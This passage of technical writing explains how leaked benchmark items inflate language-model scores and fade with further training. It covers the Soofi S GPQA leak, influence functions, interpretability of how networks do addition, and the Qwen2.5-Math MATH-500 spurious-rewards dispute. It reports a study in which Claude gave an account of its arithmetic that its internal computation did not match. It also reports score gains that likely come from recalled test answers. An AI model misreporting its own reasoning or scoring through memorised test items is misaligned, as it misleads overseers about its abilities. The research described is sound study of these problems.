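Many recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, repeating the test questions 12 times added 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 repetitions made no detectable difference. In another run, they inserted the questions early and then continued with clean text. After five Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times.

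They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The difference was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an update made at step t₁ that directly survives to step t₂ is

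w = Π (1 − γᵢλ), multiplied over the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂.

With a learning rate (γ) of 0.0003 and weight decay (λ) of 0.1, each training step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update's contribution to the weights, and after 100,000 steps 5% is left. Bordt and colleagues use this formula to estimate that by the end of training OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Their small model forgot faster than the formula predicts. For the largest models they have only the formula, and by that measure most of Llama 3's training data had not faded completely.

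### Dose and timing

*The Contamination Paradox* offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It argues that how much a model memorises a test set depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss relative to everything else it has to learn). The relevant measure of contamination is therefore the share of test items in the training data, not the number of copies. A hundred copies of MATH made up 2% of the training text of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but it would take more than 200,000 copies to make up 2% of the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 70B.

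Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same dilution in their own models. When they trained contaminated models for longer on fresh text, the loss on the test solutions rose, whereas it fell for uncontaminated models.

Share and size don't explain everything; the kind of test also matters. For Bordt and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model, a single copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.003% of the training text, yet four copies added more than 15 points. A much smaller dose can raise a multiple-choice score because the model needs only a slight preference for the right option, whereas a MATH problem requires a whole solution.

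How much of the advantage remains also depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, forgetting stopped before the advantage reached zero, even though the test items made up an ever smaller share of the training text. Complete forgetting seems to require new text. The remaining advantage was smallest for questions that appeared mainly at the start of training and largest for questions spread evenly through it.

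### Leaked items that resurfaced

In these experiments, "forgotten" means that the model no longer scores better on the items for having seen them. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether that advantage can return. They took four existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families and trained two versions of each on 25 billion more tokens. One version's first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items, and the other version's training data left the items out.

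The exposed version's scores spiked and then fell back, and by the end the two versions performed about equally. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both the same further training on the benchmarks' official training problems, with no test items. Some models learned from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the exposed versions scored more than 2 points higher in every case but one, and about 4 points higher in the smallest model.

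After supervised fine-tuning, the exposed models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also led, by less, on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, and on HumanEval, another programming test. The exposed models had apparently learned some usable skills from the leaked items as well as memorizing answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the items' high quality and their format, which matched the test prompt exactly, helped.

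The individual gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so if two models both score around 60% and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Each version also came from a single training run. The evidence is that nearly all the gaps widened in the same direction across two model families and two subjects. The effect could be larger than it appears, because the makers of the original models may already have trained them on some of the items.

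Schaeffer and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with this. In models trained on more than ten copies of the test set, fine-tuning on MATH's training problems raised the loss on the test solutions, which suggests that it overwrote what they had memorised. But those models were much smaller and still had the test text well memorised when fine-tuning began, and a higher loss on the official solutions does not necessarily mean a lower score. Together the two experiments suggest that later training can either remove the effect of a leak or bring it back, so a developer who finds no inflation in a base model should check again after the final stage of training.

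### GPQA Diamond in the Soofi S training data

An accident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to recognise the effect of training on test items when there is no otherwise identical model trained without them. Soofi S is an open German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. Its makers had listed their training data source by source, and soon after the release outsiders found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in one of the datasets. GPQA Diamond is the benchmark's most widely reported subset.

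The revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding. The dataset, QA-base, was meant to contain paraphrased practice questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its publishers released all the questions in one file with the default label "train". The consortium's software selected files by label, so reworded GPQA questions entered the dataset in both English and machine-translated German. An audit found that the same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the report had used for evaluation.

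The makers had watched the scores during this stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 11.1 points. This did not stand out because, over the same period, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics exam questions.

In hindsight, Droste and colleagues describe the rise as slow inflation that looks just like real improvement. Their data do not show how much of it was inflation. The whole gain amounts to 22 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, and the model was improving on clean tests too. The closest thing to a control is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the original report put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of it on GPQA Diamond.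 Soofi S led by only 0.6 points on the English average without GPQA, which makes the GPQA lead look suspicious, but it also led by 15.4 points on 500 competition problems that the audit did not flag.

The forgetting results give little reason to think that Soofi S forgot the leaked GPQA questions. It trained on about 27 trillion tokens, far beyond the Chinchilla amount, but QA-base was added in the last quarter of the main training, spread evenly through the mixture, while the learning rate was falling. A low learning rate also slows weight decay. The GPQA questions were only a fraction of QA-base, which was itself about 0.05% of that mixture, but the multiple-choice experiments show that small doses can matter. To find out whether they mattered here, someone would have to repeat that stage without the leaked questions, and the full run took about 253,000 GPU-hours.

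The consortium removed GPQA from its results for every model it compared, withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included it, and released a corrected dataset. It now addresses the cause by checking each source against an approved list based on the benchmark's original publication. It also screens training data for word sequences that match test items, though such filters tend to miss paraphrases like these. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a member of the consortium, confirmed the model's results on private test data. That supports the general scores, but it does not show what Soofi S would have scored on GPQA Diamond.

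### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training-data attribution tries to estimate the same counterfactual from a single finished model. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). An influence function calculates how the trained parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the loss on a test question.

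Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. For an example z, the gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss on z fastest. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Removing z changes the loss on a test question q by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A large positive value means the model would do worse on q without z. If the formula were exact, it would give the left bracket in the comparison of seen and unseen items, but in units of loss rather than accuracy.

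Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that number for everything. Its training values are 1, 2 and 6. With the loss (θ − z)²/2, the best prediction is the mean, θ = 3, and H = 1. For a test value of 5, the loss is 2. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training value 6 and 3 − 5 = −2 for the test value, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would raise the test loss by (1/3)(−2)(−3) = 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5 and a test loss of 6.125, a rise of 4.125. The formula gets the direction right but predicts only about half the rise, because it is accurate only for small changes and the 6 is a third of the training data.

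Language models are trained on billions of examples, so this error is smaller for them, but there are other sources of error. H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it, and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the method to study whether models answer reasoning questions in the same way as factual ones. They took two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. They compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they checked whether the answer appeared in any of the 500 most influential documents.

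| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Documents that influenced the models' answers to one reasoning question also tended to influence their answers to others of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to carry out the procedure, for example as a formula or code. Factual questions had little such overlap. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a method from many demonstrations instead of storing individual answers.

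The five million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so an answer missing from the top 500 may have been in a document that nobody ranked. A well-known fact also appears in many more documents than the result of one particular calculation, which by itself would explain some of the difference. The questions were simple and the models could mostly answer them, so the study provides little evidence about harder reasoning or published benchmark items.

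Influence functions also may not reliably predict the effect of removing a document. Bordt and colleagues retrained their models partly to avoid the approximation errors that earlier researchers had found. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were often poor in deep networks and depended on details such as weight decay. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that influence functions poorly predict the result of retraining a neural network from scratch without an example. They better predict what happens when training continues from the finished model with the example given less weight and the model's other predictions are kept nearly the same.

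*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied a related gradient-based method to a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary keyword search was better than this method at finding documents that stated a given fact, but worse at finding documents that changed the model's output. The documents that contain an answer can therefore differ from those that influence the output. This makes Ruis and colleagues' table harder to interpret, because it counts only documents that do both.

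A document's effect on a model may also have no single true value. Two training runs on the same data give different models because the starting weights and the order of examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore studies how a document changes the range of outputs across many runs, and shows that influence functions can be derived as a measure of that change. It also argues that it makes little sense to attribute a model's behaviour to a document whose presence makes no measurable difference, as with the early leaks in Bordt and colleagues' longer runs.

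## Addition: networks whose method has been read from the inside

Retraining a model without a document shows whether the document changed an answer, but not how the model computes the answer. Researchers have traced that computation for sums of small numbers. In the clearest case, a small transformer memorised part of an addition table and later replaced the memorised answers with a method that works for the whole table.

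### A long delay between memorising and learning

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the rest. Most of the operations were modular, so the numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 80 + 50 is 130 − 113 = 17. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the examples, not from their digits.

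Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training pairs right within 1,000 updates, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other pairs until about 100,000 updates, and took almost a million to master them. They called this late jump "grokking". Anyone who tested the network after 50,000 updates would have correctly concluded that it had so far only memorised its training pairs.

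The delay depends on the set-up. For one operation, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made the network take 40% to 50% longer to learn the rest. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose at almost the same time. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised up to 95% of the table but never learned the remainder in the time allowed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from mathematical tasks. Learning therefore does not require grokking, but grokking is useful to researchers because the network memorises first and learns later.

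### Numbers as angles, sums as rotations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon got these right, and after around 10,000 passes through the training data it also got nearly all the others right.

The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. Adding two numbers then means rotating by one angle and then the other, and the answer wraps around automatically because a full turn returns to the start.

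For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. On a circle divided into seven steps of 51.4°, 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c by the cosine of the angle between the sum and c, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.

One circle gives the right answer only a narrow lead. Modulo 113, the next-best candidate would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds. In the small example, a second circle could move two steps for each unit:

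| Candidate answer | Score, first circle | Score, second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other, so the correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with speeds, or frequencies, of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps per unit.

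A transformer has no operation for adding angles, so it stores the sine and cosine of each one and combines them with a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for frequency k.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the scores that the network gives its candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency.

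The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring what it can still do. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance, so those frequencies were necessary. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the loss fell by 70%, so the five were sufficient and the network did better without the rest.

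### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look back through its training for the general method before it affected the test score. They used two measures. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies and measures how well the network would do with the general method alone. Excluded loss removes them and measures how well the network would do on its training pairs without the general method, relying mostly on memory.

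| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For 8,000 epochs, one was forming in this network while its test results barely changed. The training score could not reflect the change in method either, because the network already answered the training pairs correctly. The test score jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost its memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with its answers to unseen pairs.

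Weight decay, the routine shrinking of every parameter, seems to drive the change. With this experiment's settings, a parameter that training did not keep reinforcing would lose half its value in about 690 updates. The circular method needs smaller parameters than a store of thousands of separate answers, and it solves the training pairs equally well. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, but they trained it on random batches, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

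By the end, the network was using the general method even for the pairs it had once memorised. Seeing those pairs thousands of times had not led to lasting memorisation. Du and colleagues' networks, by contrast, memorised their false sums, because no general method could produce those answers.

Both measures need the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used them to predict when it would grok. Reading this one small network took a great deal of manual work.

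Researchers can also misread a network by looking for the wrong pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, using a version of frequency analysis suited to multiplication, and found a simple structure, as with addition. The network uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which made the method seem less orderly than the one for addition. The paper attributes this to the way those analyses were done.

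### Swapping values between two prompts

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Ablation, the simplest intervention, is crude because removing a component can disrupt a network even if the component has nothing to do with the answer. Activation patching is gentler because it inserts a value from another prompt, which is at least a value the network produces in normal use.

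Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to find the parts of several language models that do arithmetic. One of their prompts was "226 − 68 =", to which the answer is 158. They paired it with a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", to which the answer is 38, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the output of every component.
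2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one component with its stored output from the other prompt.
3. Measure how far the model has moved from 158 towards 38.

If P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it, the effect is

E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

Suppose replacing one layer's output raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60. Then E = ½ (4 + 0.5) = 2.25, and the layer clearly matters. A component that responds only to the equals sign would score about 0, because both prompts contain one. The second prompt therefore determines what patching can find. These prompts differ in both numbers and in the operation, so a high score does not show which of the three the component handles.

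To check that they had found the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuit still accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on their measure. They used only sums the model got right, so the figure applies only to how the model reaches correct answers.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

Patching tests components that someone has chosen in advance. An attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and an output, can suggest which components to test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

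Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neuron layers with 30 million units called features, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then draw a graph with arrows between features. Each arrow's weight is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Some heat maps similarly divide a model's output into shares, but this graph also shows the steps between input and output. Where the imitation differs from the real model, the graph contains an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

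Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. A graph of the model's computation showed two paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other worked out the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". The only number that fits both results is 95. The graph did not show either of the more obvious methods the paper mentions, which were recalling a memorised answer and using the method taught in school.

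This method relies partly on memory, because the model has stored that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs such an intermediate entry. Each number adds its own share to a feature's input, and the feature becomes active when the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. If its input is above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs contain the same four numbers and so have the same combined input. The model therefore needs to recognise particular combinations first and then group them by their result.

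The researchers tested the two paths by changing features in the real model. They reversed each feature's value, which is stronger than switching it off. When they did this to "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed while the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which is the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the rough-size features, the last-digit path was unaffected. The interventions clearly support two separate paths, but they do not confirm every detail. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

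Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then asked the model how it had got 95. It described a correct method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them, by imitating explanations in its training text.

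The best evidence that the model had learned something general is that it used the same features in text where memorized answers to questions such as "36 + 59" would not have helped. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement had started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model was about to predict an end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

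### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter. Understanding even a short prompt took a few hours of human work.

The imitation is also incomplete. Its outputs differed from those of Haiku's neuron layers by a normalised error of 21.7%. In a representative graph for a smaller model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest began in error nodes. Researchers then prune the graphs to make them readable, which removes more detail. These figures describe the method in general, so the unexplained share for 36 + 59 may be larger or smaller.

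The graphs also take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words each step draws on, though this is sometimes the important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so this is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use such graphs to tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out.

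Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, according to a review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath on the website Neuronpedia.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and found a messier method than Haiku's two paths. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers, and most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons responded when one of the numbers was even, or when the result left a particular remainder when divided by a certain number.

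No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and another for results from 140 to 160 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor memorisation of the training data.

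They tested the idea by switching off the neurons for one rule at a time. On the sums the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The effect on other sums was smaller. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

These findings are good evidence that the model doesn't use a simple lookup table. There are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers with a result of up to 1,000, and the researchers needed only 3,200 neurons for each operation. Each rule also covers many sums, including ones the model has never seen. But the rules are less reliable than an algorithm. When Llama 3 8B got a sum wrong, as many relevant rules applied as in sums it got right, if not more, but together they gave the correct answer slightly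 less support.

The training history also differed from grokking. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in training, and Nikankin and colleagues examined those from step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no earlier method that the rules had replaced. This does not rule out a brief stage of memorisation before step 23,000.

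Whether a network's method counts as an algorithm or a bag of rules depends partly on how researchers describe it. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule and counted a neuron as following one if the overlap was large enough, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and again found circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 fits both accounts, because it follows a partial rule and its response repeats with a period of 10. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with both papers, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit on any circle.

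### Later work on addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to make 14, then converting 14 to February. If large models used the circular method of Nanda and colleagues' network, they should instead count months on a circle of 12. Llama does represent the months as a circle, but doesn't use that circle for the sum.

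The researchers showed this by patching in both directions. When they inserted the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114. The same 28 neurons in one layer helped to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The model had therefore learned one method for several kinds of question, which a correct answer about August could not show by itself.

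A benchmark can also miss a skill when the model's final answer is wrong. The model often failed on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions the model had got wrong, they recovered the correct sum (30 in the October example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

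*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 models process the units, tens and hundreds along different pathways, even though they read a number such as 147 as a single token. The four models tested scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions, but no one could have inferred the separate pathways from those scores.

Carrying seems to be the weak point. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the carry in large models as a noisy, continuous signal that the model has to round. A sum such as 2,499 + 3,502 would be risky for such a model, because the last three digits add up to 1,001, barely enough for a carry. If the noise pushed the signal below the threshold, the answer would be 5,001 instead of 6,001. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that this account predicts long sums with a digit off by one, and examines whether the same fault explains mistakes in multiplication.

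A network can learn to carry properly if its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers in a suitable format, and found that it represented the carry explicitly. The paper argues that this is consistent with findings that large models learn partial rules, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. That is plausible, but the difference may also be due to the small model having only one task to learn.

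*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes more generally that a single label such as "addition" can cover several interacting mechanisms. There is also some evidence that the mechanisms do not depend on how a problem is worded. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports earlier findings that models given a word problem first form an abstract representation of the operation, which stays the same when the wording changes, and then compute the result.

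### Components that recall text word for word

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the components behind memorised text in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model whose training text is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

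They then shortened each opening until the model no longer continued with the stored text. This showed them where a single token makes the difference between recall and new text. For instance, after a passage that introduces a Polish weightlifter, the stored text ends the sentence and begins the next with "He", while without recall the model would continue with "who competed". They patched between pairs of prompts on either side of such points to search for the connections that start recall and those that keep it going.

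For both jobs, at most 5% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce at least 85% of its behaviour. The circuits that start recall could also keep it going, but those that only keep it going could not start it. Circuits that block recall of Wikipedia text also worked on program code, emails and web pages, whereas those that trigger it depended more on the type of text. Lasy and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of the same model, which found that one attention head in an early layer focuses on rare tokens and is crucial to recall. An unusual word may therefore trigger recall of a stored passage.

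These circuits are less certain than the circular method for addition. Lasy and colleagues cite work showing that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour vary considerably with how researchers replace the other components, and patching has recently attracted wider criticism. Their definition of memorisation is also weak, because many of the examples are short biographies of athletes that follow a standard pattern, and a model could sometimes complete one word for word without having memorised it. The researchers also could not change the content and check whether the answer changed correctly, as one can with a sum, because a memorised sentence follows no rule that they could test.

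## Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 test

Recall is harder to detect on a mathematics problem than on a passage of Wikipedia, because a model that has stored the answer may also be able to work it out. The most closely studied example is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in 2024, on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems from the MATH competition benchmark. Researchers began to argue about this score when it rose after training that gave the model no information about which answers were right.

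### Higher scores from random rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally uses a program to check each final answer and reward the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with progressively worse reward signals. They trained the model on a different set of competition problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

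| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Solutions picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. With Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards mostly left the score about the same or lowered it.

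Part of the gain came from a low starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a question, sharply lowers the original model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to what it could already do without the template. Shao and colleagues report on their project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the task beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone credits training with better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

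Random rewards therefore may not have taught the model any mathematics. The dispute is over whether they led it to apply a useful method it already had, recall stored answers, or both.

### Why random rewards do not cancel out

The training method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Random rewards should raise a solution's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, keeps them from doing so.

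Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping ignores pushes that would take r further outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, but allows pushes back towards it. With random rewards, the average push is

G(r) = +μ if r < 1 − ε, 0 if r is within the range, and −μ if r > 1 + ε,

where μ is positive. Wu and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.2. If a token's old probability was 0.85, its range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and the only systematic push is upwards. If the old probability was 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the token can meet a push from either side. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

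When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs still rose or fell by chance.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues identified one such likely behaviour. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of solutions with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

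If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. That is roughly half the gain from random rewards. The calculation is crude because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

Shao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The habit of using Python therefore helps Qwen2.5-Math in particular, and bringing it out accounts for a good part of the gain from training.

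Writing Python does not account for all of the gain in the MATH-500 score. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded solutions only if they contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as expected, but the reward for wrong answers raised the score as much as before. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study and mention other behaviors that training may bring out, such as repeating less text.

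### Questions completed from memory

Wu and colleagues proposed that the model had seen MATH-500 and that training helped it retrieve the answers. To test for exposure, they cut off each question partway through and had the model continue. They counted how often it reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly after seeing the first 60% of a question.

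| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen2.5-Math scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. When given only 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math completed the rest word for word in 39.2% of cases.

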